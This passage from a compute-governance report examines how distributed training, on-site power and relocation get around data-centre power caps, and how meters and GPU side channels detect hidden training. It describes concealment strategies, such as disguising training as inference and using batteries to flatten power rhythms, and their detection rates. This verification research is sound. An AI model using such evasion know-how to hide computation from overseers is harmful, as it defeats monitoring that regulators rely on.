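Nobody has split a training run among sites at anything like 10 GW, but there is decent evidence for the principle. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres 1,000 km apart, and kept more than 96% of the speed it got from a single site. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*.

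Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get the power. Long links add points of failure, and the operator has to get permits and find skilled workers in 23 places instead of one. Future training methods might also need to send more data between sites than the cables can carry. But a request to connect more than 200 MW to the grid can take over 55 months, so several smaller requests may be quicker. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of power in any one place is unlikely to slow AI much.

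This conclusion applies to local grid shortages. The plan would not avoid a law like the Senate's moratorium bill, because even the smallest of the 23 sites would draw 300 MW, fifteen times the bill's threshold.

### What division does to a limit on each site

Suppose a government caps every data centre at 20 MW, and an operator openly runs eight of them as one system. Over 90 days, the eight sites perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If a divided run needs 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result, this is equivalent to about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP at a single site. That is more than five times the training compute the cap was supposed to allow, and about twice that of a typical recent frontier run. Pauses for communication like those in Covenant-72B's training would reduce this by another 5%.

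Electricity meters would record all the energy used at the eight sites, so a cap on the operator's or the country's total energy use would apply to the whole run. Dividing the work would leave the operator worse off under such a cap, because the eight sites together use 345,600 megawatt-hours, whereas one 160 MW site could have trained an equally good model with 230,400. With Epoch AI's fast private links, the extra energy would be no more than about 5%.

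Whether the eight sites break a per-site rule depends on whether the rule counts them together. S. 4214 does so for connected sites controlled by one company. New York's S.10642 combines only facilities at the same site, so eight 19 MW data centres in different towns would each fall below its threshold. That is reasonable for a law about local environments and electricity bills, because each town's grid has to supply only 19 MW, and a grid operator might even prefer the load to be spread out this way. But it leaves a large gap if the government's aim is to slow AI.

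A rule that adds together sites under common control may also miss training runs spread across sites that no single company controls. At least 70 participants contributed chips over the course of Covenant-72B's training, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. At present, such projects are too small to matter much to a government worried about frontier models.

Lowering the threshold would help only up to a point. At the power density that Epoch AI assumes for GB200 racks, Marin's 11 racks would draw about 2 MW, so a site of that size can already train a fairly large model without dividing the run. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that even groups of about 5,000 chips, which would draw about 8 MW per site with H100s, could together carry out a large training run. They conclude that an international agreement might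 have to monitor relatively small data centres, which is one reason they would rather track chips than buildings. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses a model to show that training runs above legal compute thresholds appear feasible from small sites at a steeply rising cost, although this result is extrapolated far beyond any tested scale.

### Why inference divides more easily

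Inference requires little communication between sites. Each request is separate, so an operator can put a copy of the finished model at every site and send each user to whichever one has room. A 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes of text, while a single compressed update in the Covenant-72B run was about 2 GB. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to police training. A cluster with a deliberately slow outside connection could still run inference but couldn't take part efficiently in a divided training run.

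An inference site only needs enough memory to hold the model. NVIDIA (2026) describes running what it calls frontier-class models on eight linked DGX Sparks, which are desktop computers. If each site had enough users to fill its batches, ten 2 MW sites could answer nearly as many prompts as one 20 MW site.

Much of the work of developing a model can be divided easily among smaller sites. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts is inference, and the sites doing it can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each new version. In INTELLECT-2, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way over the internet, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computation as the ones doing the training.

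Most research experiments are small, separate runs, which an operator can also place wherever there is power. At the companies that have published figures, the final training run takes less than a quarter of the research computing. A strict power limit on each site would therefore leave most of a developer's work unaffected, even if there were no way to divide the final run.

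## Are on-site generation and relocation easier ways around than software?

On-site generation is the most direct way around a rule that counts only electricity from the grid, because a data centre with its own power plant can grow as large as its fuel supply allows. It doesn't help with a rule that counts all the power a site uses. Relocation gets around either kind of rule if the chips can move too. Both options take longer and cost much more than installing better software, but they let an operator run more machines, which software mostly can't.

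### What the grid meter records

The grid meter sits where a site's wires join the public network, and engineers call everything on the site's side "behind the meter". *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) describes several ways to power a data centre. The table applies them to a site that uses 1,000 MW at full load.

| Arrangement | Reading at the grid meter |
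|---|---|
| Grid supply, with generators only for backup | 1,000 MW |
| Grid supply plus 250 MW of on-site generation | 750 MW |
| 1,200 MW on-site plant, with grid imports limited to 250 MW | 0 to 250 MW |
| 1,200 MW on-site plant that can only export | No imports; up to 200 MW of exports |
| No grid connection | No meter |

Gas turbines, piston engines and fuel cells all lower the reading in the same way. A battery only shifts it in time.

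If a plant that used to supply the public starts supplying a data centre instead, the grid loses that power even though the data centre imports nothing from it. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County. They therefore attached a condition that, when ERCOT asks, the data centre must cut its use or switch to backup generators, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

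### How many data centres plan to power themselves

By June 2026, developers had announced 59 U.S. data centres with about 90 GW of their own generation, according to Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report from the data company Cleanview. This was more than a quarter of all planned U.S. data centre capacity, but only about 2 GW was operating, three-quarters of it at xAI's two Colossus sites. By the autumn, plans exceeded 115 GW, with 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026).

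Developers won't build all of this. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* forecast 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027, depending on delays. Holbrook and colleagues are more optimistic because they count 75 GW of binding equipment orders. But they also describe buyers who ordered turbines without a site for them, so even a binding order may not lead to a working plant at a data centre.

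Cost does little to deter companies from building their own power plants. A plant for an off-grid site with 1 GW of computers typically costs about $5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling AI answers can bring in $100 billion a year from that much computing, which would pay for the plant in about 20 days. Thomas puts the revenue at $10–12 billion a year, in line with what Microsoft agreed to pay to rent computing in New Jersey. At that rate, paying for the plant would take five or six months. On either estimate, a company that waits several years for a grid connection loses more revenue than the plant would cost.

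### Air permits and breakdowns

A gas plant frees a developer from the grid operator's queue but requires an air permit. Under the main federal threshold, most gas plants of this kind face a long review if they would emit more than 250 tons of any one pollutant in a year at full output. A 259 MW plant with good pollution controls would reach that threshold for nitrogen oxides.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows how developers try to stay below the emissions threshold. In November 2025, the project applied for permits for two separate gas plants on one campus. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the applicant offered to limit it to 248.9 tons. Splitting a site and promising to run it below capacity, the two tactics combined here, also work against some power thresholds. The state found a limit so close to the threshold impractical to enforce, and the applicant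 lowered it to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications and switched to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which produce electricity without burning the gas and should emit about 37 tons a year.

Fuel cells didn't end the delays. In July 2026, New Mexico's top land official rejected the project's gas pipeline, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). In August, the state's Supreme Court paused the air-permit proceedings. Approval can be much faster in Texas, which authorised a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee.

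xAI avoided one local regulator by putting its power plant across a state line. Colossus 2's computers are in Memphis, a few hundred metres from Mississippi, and the turbines are on the Mississippi side. That state let them run for up to a year as "temporary" equipment without an air permit, then approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant in March 2026. The civil rights group NAACP sued in April over 27 of the turbines. A judge rejected the Justice Department's attempt to have the case dismissed, according to Jones (2026), in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, and Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports that xAI's own attempt also failed. By late October, the court had not decided whether xAI broke the law.

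On-site plants also break down. At Colossus 1, power demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second as the chips worked. Such swings wear out turbines, and xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb them. In July, an off-grid site in Virginia lost its turbines for 24 hours and ran on diesel generators. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that more developers are asking for help with broken turbines because they lack their own maintenance staff.

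Some off-grid projects plan for 99% uptime, or about 88 hours a year without power. A training run can save its progress and resume, so it would lose little more than 1% of its computation. Customers of a live service would find such outages much harder to accept.

### When the regulator wants data centres off the grid

In the summer of 2026, the U.S. government treated on-site generation as a way to protect the grid. PJM expected demand to reach nearly 163,000 MW on July 2, during a heatwave, and asked the Department of Energy for emergency powers over large customers' backup generators. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) presented the department's response as an instruction to data centres, but its orders were narrower.

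The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended the first order from July 3 to July 7. It let PJM require backup generators to run only as a last resort before cutting off customers' electricity, or once cuts had begun. It exempted generators at hospitals, emergency call centres and other critical facilities. PJM came close to using this authority on the evening of July 2. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) gave PJM the same authority again on July 14.

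A 100 MW data centre that switched entirely to its generators would fully serve the order's purpose by freeing 100 MW for air conditioners, and it could keep every chip running. The generators would make the air dirtier, which was the objection in the Center for Progressive Reform's *PJM Emergency Energy Generation Order Request for Eastern U.S. Heatwave*. They protect very little AI output in these emergencies, because slowing the chips for a few hours a year would lose very little computation.

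### Which electricity should a rule count?

A rule meant to prevent blackouts should count the power a site takes from the grid when supply is short. Counting the rest of its electricity would discourage generation that helps the grid. But it also has to cover power plants that stop supplying the public, as the rules in Texas do.

Grid imports are also a reasonable measure for a rule about electricity bills, because they largely determine which lines and power stations the utility has to pay for. But they don't measure the effect on fuel prices. About 60% of American households heat or cook with gas, and Matthias Fripp of the think tank Energy Innovation has warned that demand from data centres could raise gas prices, according to Newsroom America.

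A rule that counts only the electricity a data centre imports from the grid can increase emissions. In *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%*, Day and Chediak (2026) base the 20% figure on 99 proposed plants running at typical rates, and note that developers probably won't build them all. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimates that building every planned on-site plant would produce 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year by 2035, 152 million more than if the same data centres used the grid. An emissions rule therefore needs to account for all the electricity a data centre uses and the fuel that produced it.

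A rule meant to slow AI has to count power generated on site as well as power from the grid, because a chip does the same work on either. The threshold in S. 4214's hardware test doesn't mention the grid, so a campus can't avoid the test by generating its own power. The GRID Act would make large new sites leave the grid, but it wouldn't limit how much an AI company with enough gas could build.

### Moving to another state or country

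Moving a project is fairly cheap before construction starts. After that, the operator can move the chips but not the substation or the cooling plant.

In August 2026, 127 U.S. jurisdictions besides New York State had data centre moratoria, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). At least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, were blocked or delayed in the first quarter of the year. These counts don't show how many projects went ahead somewhere else. *Bloom Report Signals Shift to On-Site Power for AI Data Centers* (everything PE) describes an industry survey's forecast that Texas will have nearly 30% of the U.S. market by 2028 because power is available there. This is weak evidence because it is a forecast and comes from Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for on-site power.

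Ohio's experience suggests that limits on grid connections may not make projects relocate. The utility AEP Ohio paused agreements with new data centres from March 2023 to July 2025. Meta and another developer, EdgeConneX, stayed near Columbus and began building their own gas plants, with a combined 736 MW under construction by June 2026. Thomas attributes this partly to the utility's inability to keep up with demand.

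The best-known case of restrictions pushing data centres abroad is Singapore, which stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed selectively in 2022. Developers built heavily in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, although cheaper land and power also attracted them. Amsterdam's pause, which began in 2019, lasted only about a year, too short to show much. Around Dublin, the grid operator largely stopped offering new connections, but Irish data centres' electricity use kept rising because sites with existing contracts could still expand.

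AI data centres have little need to be near their users. A site 5,000 km away adds about 50 milliseconds to the round trip through optical fibre, which hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to generate. The delay doesn't affect a training run on a single site.

Finance matters more, because lenders want a tenant with a long contract and tenants want a credible completion date. A developer that moves may have to renegotiate with both. Project Matador in Texas, with plans for up to 17 GW, had no tenant as of mid-2026 and had seen no noticeable construction for months. Security concerns are another reason to stay in familiar places, because AI developers have to protect their trained models from theft and some government customers won't accept foreign sites.

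### The export clause in S. 4214

Chip supply is probably the strongest restraint on moving abroad, and S. 4214, a U.S. Senate bill, would restrict it. From the day of enactment, the bill would ban exports to any country without comparable laws. The ban would cover chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models "at scale". It would also apply to reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a country.

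To count as comparable, another country's laws would have to match those that Congress must pass to end the moratorium, including government approval of AI products before release and union jobs at data centres. Probably no country has all of these, so the clause would at first ban AI hardware exports to almost every country, including close allies. The clause would also outlast the moratorium, because the bill gives the clause no end date.

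The clause would make it hard for an American company to build a new site in, say, Canada with the NVIDIA chips it can't install at home. NVIDIA has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but U.S. export law already applies to some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, so the ban could probably cover NVIDIA's too.

The clause restricts shipments of hardware, so it would not affect chips that are already running abroad. An American developer could still rent computing at an existing foreign site and send its software and models there. Chinese companies could keep building with Chinese chips. The ban also depends on exporters knowing what a buyer will do with the equipment, and a buyer can lie. The clause could greatly slow relocation while American designs dominate the chip market, but it would give other countries a strong reason to develop alternatives.

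### Cost and speed compared with software

If the limit counts only grid electricity, the operator of the 20 MW example site can double its effective compute by generating another 20 MW itself. At the typical cost of $5 million per megawatt of computers, a plant for another 16 MW of equipment would cost about $80 million, excluding chips. xAI built Colossus 1 in about four months with mobile generators. But Project Jupiter applied for its permits in November 2025, and Holbrook and colleagues don't expect it to receive gas before April 2027.

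At Epoch AI's central guess of a tenfold gain a year, better algorithms and data would double the site's effective compute in about three and a half months. At the low rate of 1.6-fold, doubling would take about 18 months. The operator could do this under any of the limits, without a permit, a power plant or new chips. Software is therefore the easier route for most operators, and the only one of the two that works when a rule applies to all the site's power.

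The operator can also combine a power plant with better software, and the gains multiply. The plant has an advantage over software because rivals don't share it. In the earlier two-year comparison with new chips, a developer with frozen power ended up with a quarter of its rival's effective compute. If the freeze applied only to grid electricity, the developer could close that gap by using its own generators to double its total power each year.

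## What can an electricity meter reveal about the computation behind it?

A meter that covers all of a site's electricity, including any it generates itself, records how much energy the site uses. That is enough to enforce a cap on megawatt-hours. An official trying to slow AI also needs to know how much computation the energy powered, and perhaps whether it was used for training or inference. Meter readings are weak evidence of the amount of computation but, if they are frequent enough, fairly good evidence of large-scale training.

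Over 90 days, the meter at the 20 MW example site would record 43,200 megawatt-hours. If the building holds H100s working with 16-bit numbers, that energy could power at most 9.7 × 10^25 operations. If it holds Rubins working with 8-bit numbers, the maximum is 6.2 × 10^26. Poor utilisation could cut either figure by more than half. An inspector who counted the chips could rule out some of these possibilities, but a lot of uncertainty remains even for a single chip of a known model.

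### Power and the number of operations

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, describe a chip's power with a simple equation:

P = rF + P₀

P is the power the chip draws, F is the number of operations it performs per second, and r is the energy each operation takes. P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip would draw without doing any arithmetic. A verifier, an outside party that checks whether an operator keeps to a limit, can measure P. If r and P₀ were constant, the verifier could find F by subtracting P₀ from P and dividing by r.

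But r depends on what the chip is doing. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes more circuitry than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. Transistors use energy when they switch, and multiplying zeros switches fewer of them. Fetching numbers from more distant memory also takes more energy. A faster clock doesn't change r by itself, because it raises the power and the number of operations in the same proportion, but it needs a higher voltage, which increases the energy used per operation.

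The team measured these effects on an NVIDIA A100, the predecessor to the H100, by running the same matrix multiplication with every combination of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements.

| What changes | Effect on energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5-fold |
| Data | 1.88-fold |
| Memory arrangement | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | about 1.5-fold (estimated) |

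The voltage figure is an estimate from typical chip voltages, because the researchers couldn't set the clock speed on the computing platform. The memory effect is small because this kind of multiplication spends most of its time on arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues expect a larger effect in work that spends more time waiting for memory, as text generation often does.

The most efficient combination used 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the least efficient used 19.5. One kilowatt-hour could therefore power 1.8 × 10^17 operations or 4.6 × 10^18, about 25 times as many.

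The overhead also varies. When idle, the A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending partly on how recently it had been busy. Cooling adds to the uncertainty at a whole site. If a verifier at the 20 MW site couldn't tell whether 1 MW was going to cooling or to servers, that 1 MW could be powering about 780 H100s.

### How much computation could go undeclared?

Once a verifier has confirmed that the work an operator declared actually ran, it wants to know whether the chips did anything else. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of undeclared computation that the power record can't exclude, as a share of the machine's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the machine could perform over the same period at its peak speed in the declared number format. β can exceed 1 because undeclared work might use a faster format.

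Energy and time both limit the hidden work. An honest run of the declared work could use a range of energies. If it used an amount near the bottom of that range, the chip could spend the difference on undeclared operations and the total would still look normal. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. β is the smaller of these two limits:

energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F_max)

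time limit = (1 − h) × γ

In these formulas, h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could take, and r_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could take. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead, F_max is the chip's peak speed in the declared format, and γ is the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one.

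On the A100, declared 16-bit operations cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and hidden 8-bit operations cost at least 0.51. The overhead was uncertain by 41 watts after an allowance for meter error. The peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 8-bit operations run twice as fast. If the declared work uses 42% of capacity, the formulas give:

energy limit = 0.90 + 0.26 = 1.16

time limit = 0.58 × 2 = 1.16

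This is the worst case because declared work that used more of the capacity would leave less time for hidden work, and declared work that used less would leave less spare energy. So even a verifier who has a perfect meter and has checked the number format can't rule out hidden work that exceeds the chip's full capacity in its declared format.

A real operator probably couldn't hide as much as the worst case allows, because that would require the lowest-energy declared work, the lowest overhead and the lowest-energy hidden work all at once. When the team tried to hide work on a real A100, the most it could conceal from the meter was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. Still, at the 20 MW site, that fraction over 90 days is 4.0 × 10^25 operations, about the same as the site's whole training run at 40% utilisation.

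### What extra checks would add

More information can bring β down to 0.059. The table adds one check or assumption at a time and applies each result to the example site. The conversion is rough because the β values come from A100s and the site has H100s.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Undeclared operations possible in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
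| Also, how much energy the declared work takes when the verifier re-runs it | 0.34 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Also, that hidden work costs as much energy as real language-model computation | 0.071 | 6.9 × 10^24 |
| Also, that the chip was busy throughout, so its overhead was never at the lowest level | 0.059 | 5.7 × 10^24 |

Re-running the work narrows the range of energy that an honest run could have used. This helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips, and nobody has a deployable way to check that from outside. Without the clock speed, β stays at about 1. The 0.34 figure also assumes that the verifier's and operator's chips use nearly the same energy per operation. If the chips come from different manufacturers, β might be about 0.54.

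Assuming the computation comes from a language model makes a big difference, because the 0.51 picojoule figure came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing useful. When the team ran parts of a trained language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.5 picojoules, about five times as much. The assumption seems reasonable for a verifier worried about AI, although the team tested only two configurations of one model.

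It also doesn't depend on knowing the clock speed. If the formula uses the higher energy figure for hidden work and adds no other check, the worst case falls from 1.16 to about 0.40. For declared work at 40% utilisation, it falls to 0.22, or 2.2 × 10^25 hidden operations at the example site. This is probably a fairer estimate of what a meter could miss today than either end of the published range.

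Even the lowest row of the table gives enough computation to train a sizeable model. It is twice the amount planned for the Marin run and about twelve times that of Covenant-72B, but below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

All these measurements come from energy counters on A100 chips tested one at a time. An external meter would also record power lost in conversion and used for cooling, which would make β larger. Nobody has yet worked out the bound for a whole site, where the operator can divide declared work among thousands of chips in different ways.

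### The rhythm of a training run

A power record also shows when the site used its energy. In conventional training, all the chips compute at the same time, then exchange data at the same time, so the whole site's power demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) models the power draw of AI workloads as a cycle that repeats about once a second. The chips compute for 55% to 80% of each cycle, and their power drops by roughly 30% while they exchange data. But a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes equipment to protect the grid from these swings.

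*Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes the data exchange as a brief spike in power. The disagreement doesn't matter much for detection, because either pattern repeats at every training step. The paper also notes that a single run split across several campuses would produce the same rhythm at each one. That would apply to Epoch AI's plan for 23 linked sites, which exchange gradients at every step. Sites using a method like DiLoCo would probably each have their own rhythm, since the chips within a site still work in sync.

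Inference is less regular because requests arrive at different times, and the software adds them to the batch and removes them as it generates text. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs, so its total power changes slowly.

### How a detector follows the rhythm

Step times vary during a real training run because each step lasts as long as the slowest chip takes. One overheating GPU or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A detector that looks for a single fixed frequency in the power draw can therefore easily miss the run.

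*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a Viterbi tracker, a method engineers developed to follow faint, drifting tones in sonar recordings. Astronomers have since used it to search for gravitational waves.

The tracker cuts five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. For each frame, it measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, compared with the typical strength in that frame. It then finds the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each:

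score = average of (strength of the chosen frequency − size of the jump from the previous frame)

A path loses few points for following a slow drift, but more for jumping between random peaks. A training run therefore scores highly even when it speeds up or slows down, while inference rarely produces a smooth path with strong peaks. If the score passes a threshold, the detector reports training.

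The team tested the tracker on simulated data centres. In each, a dominant workload used 90% of the AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The task was to determine whether the dominant workload was training or inference. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the tracker detected every training run with little or moderate drift and 96% of those with the most drift. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

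The meter must take at least two readings a second, and each reading must average the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Utilities' billing readings typically cover 15 minutes or more, which averages out the rhythm completely. An official would therefore have to install a faster meter, but could put it at the site's power input without needing access to the chips or software.

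A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a site that never trained a model. The team therefore also developed a test that accumulates evidence over many windows, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for a whole day.

### What it costs to hide training

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight concealment strategies at 46 settings in total. At 43 of them, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of windows. Two forms of one strategy concealed training much better than the rest in short observations, so the team simulated 200 day-long runs of each.

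| | More efficient form | Less efficient form |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows hidden | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra training computation needed | 93% | 267% |

The more efficient form is better for an operator because it hides more and costs less. Further tuning reduced its cost to 81%. For nearly all the runs that went undetected for a day, watching longer wouldn't have helped, because the evidence against them wasn't growing on average.

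Under a power cap, the extra computation has to run on the same electricity. If the 20 MW site used the more efficient form for its 90-day run, the result would be equivalent to an open run of about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.9 × 10^25. That is a loss of about half, though a few months of software progress at the rate of Epoch AI's central guess would make up for it. An operator with enough to gain might accept both the loss and a large chance of getting caught.

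The penalty estimates are less certain than the detection rates. They come from training a 30-million-parameter model on a single A100, and the penalty for a frontier model could be higher or lower. The team also tried only a limited range of strategies.

Batteries are a more practical problem, because data centres already use them to smooth power swings. xAI, for example, has 150 MW of batteries at Colossus 1. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes grid requirements that would limit how much a data centre's demand may oscillate. A site that installed storage to comply could unintentionally hide the regular power swings of training from the meter at its grid connection. Kimpson and colleagues didn't test storage large enough to flatten the load entirely. They suggest putting a second meter between the batteries and the computers, which is easy if the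 batteries serve the whole building but harder if they are inside the racks.

### Other equipment can look like training

The tracker detects a regular cycle, whatever causes it. The team simulated five loads other than model training, including a non-AI program running in a loop, regular bursts of inference requests and a power controller switching back and forth. It tested them with three classifiers that were more elaborate than the tracker and used several features of the power record. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training.

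Similar cycles occur on real grids. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion showed a data-centre oscillation of about 0.40 cycles per second, which people first mistook for a grid stability problem. Dominion also recorded an oscillation of nearly 15 cycles per second that lasted about two hours and came from a data centre's backup power units. The slower oscillation is within the range that the tracker searches, but the faster one is well outside it.

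The A100's power controller makes the chip's power draw cycle 0.31 to 0.45 times per second when its load varies, so a signal near 0.4 cycles per second wouldn't by itself show that a site was training. However, the controllers on thousands of chips probably wouldn't be synchronised, so their combined effect should be small compared with that of a synchronised training run. A verifier could also list the cycles that each site's equipment normally produces, but would need access to the equipment.

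The study's biggest weakness is that all its facility power records are synthetic. Ko and Zhu based their model of training on published measurements, and the Dominion record supports the idea that a data centre's cycle can be visible from the grid. They devised the model of inference themselves, and nobody has checked it against a real site. If real inference is more regular than the model assumes, compliant operators will trigger more false alarms. A test with real training on many GPUs and an external meter would be far more convincing.

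### Measuring closer to the chip

Measurements at the chip can distinguish training from inference in more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200 GPU and took about 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads for five seconds at a time. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't been trained on.

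The clearest sign of training was the drop in power when the chip updated the model's parameters. This step draws less power than the calculations before it because it mostly moves data in and out of memory. Accuracy was still about 95% with far fewer readings, roughly 38,000 a second, but that is still thousands of times faster than the facility meter needs to be.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For each disguise, they used a classifier that had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% for the one that was hardest to detect. Adding a test for the parameter update raised that to at least 98%. In the examples they measured, disguise reduced training speed by 28% to 69%.

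GPUs also report their own power, temperature, memory use and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second from nine GPU models, and their classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they alternated between inventing ways to disguise training, 20 families in all, and improving the classifier. It detected every disguise it had learned from, and at least 99.6% of unfamiliar ones that spread the work over several GPUs. Its detection rate was 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises it hadn't learned from.

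Rahman and Tajdari conclude that detection has the advantage over concealment, especially for training on many chips. But that advantage depends on genuine readings. An operator who controls the software could report false ones, so the method would need tamper-resistant hardware. An external probe avoids that problem, but someone has to install it next to the chip and guard it.

These classifiers all have to recognise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead checks whether a chip is doing anything other than its declared work. The verifier first records the chip's supply current while it runs each kind of permitted work. Software trained on those recordings then raises an alarm when later readings differ from them.

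On one H200 running a small language model, the method flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing hidden training, although it had learned only from permitted work. It also detected all 188 short episodes of training hidden within inference, usually within about three seconds. In 8.8 hours of permitted work, it raised one false alarm.

An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs that weren't on the declared list, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are correct if operators must declare all work, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chip had been running.

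The method also depends on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor's alarm was on for almost all of the chip's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. Other errors in the recordings were harder to notice, because the monitor missed every hidden episode and also stayed silent during permitted work. A verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor on known training runs. A busy commercial service would also have many more kinds of permitted work to record than one small model does.

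False alarms could be hard to manage on a large site. If each of the 12,549 GPUs at the example site had a monitor that raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 1,400 an hour. That rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm, but the monitor would clearly need a much lower rate, or some way to combine evidence from many chips.

The table compares the four detection methods. The percentages aren't a ranking, because each study used different workloads and a different definition of success.

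| Study | Where it measures | Tested on | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Site's power input | Simulated data centres | At least 96% of windows detected | 87% of runs caught within a day |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | GPU supply cable | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the extra test |
| Rahman and Tajdari | GPU's own readings | Nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
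| Kimpson | GPU supply cable, compared with declared work | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of windows detected |

### Why recognising training doesn't show its size

A power record can be good evidence of training but poor evidence of how much computation took place, because the two findings use different parts of the record. β depends on total energy, and many combinations of operation count and energy per operation give the same total. The tracker depends on timing and compares each frequency with others in the same few seconds, so its score is of very little use for estimating the size of the training run.

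A fast meter is therefore most useful for enforcing a rule that allows a site to run inference but forbids large-scale training. Any lasting rhythm in power draw would give inspectors a reason to visit. The meter is much less useful if the site may train models up to a set number of FLOP, because permitted training produces the same rhythm as forbidden training. In the simulation, the smaller jobs each took about 1% of the AI power. A rule that allowed much larger jobs would make the dominant run harder to detect.

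Timing can still help set an upper limit on a run's size if inspectors have counted the chips. Suppose the rhythm at the 20 MW site lasts nine days. With 16-bit numbers, the H100s could perform at most 9.7 × 10^24 operations in that time, just under the EU's threshold, however well the software used them. With 8-bit numbers, the maximum would be twice as high. This limit doesn't depend on the energy per operation, but it assumes that the detector picked up the whole run and that none of it took place elsewhere. Meters at known sites can't rule out computation at undeclared ones, so inspectors would also have to search for those.

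## Could undeclared computing be found from the electricity grid?

Undeclared computers that run on grid power leave traces in the grid's records. A hidden site drawing tens of megawatts would be hard to miss, and a small cluster with its own meter would be easier to spot than one might expect. A small cluster that shares a meter with a larger business is much harder to find, because in that case the records can only narrow down where inspectors should look.

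### How utilities account for their electricity

Electricity leaves a power station on high-voltage transmission lines. Substations lower the voltage and split the flow, first among regions and then among neighbourhoods. From the last substation, feeder lines carry roughly 6 MW each to small transformers near customers, and the power then passes through each customer's meter. The United States has about 200,000 feeders, and most have a monitor where they leave the substation.

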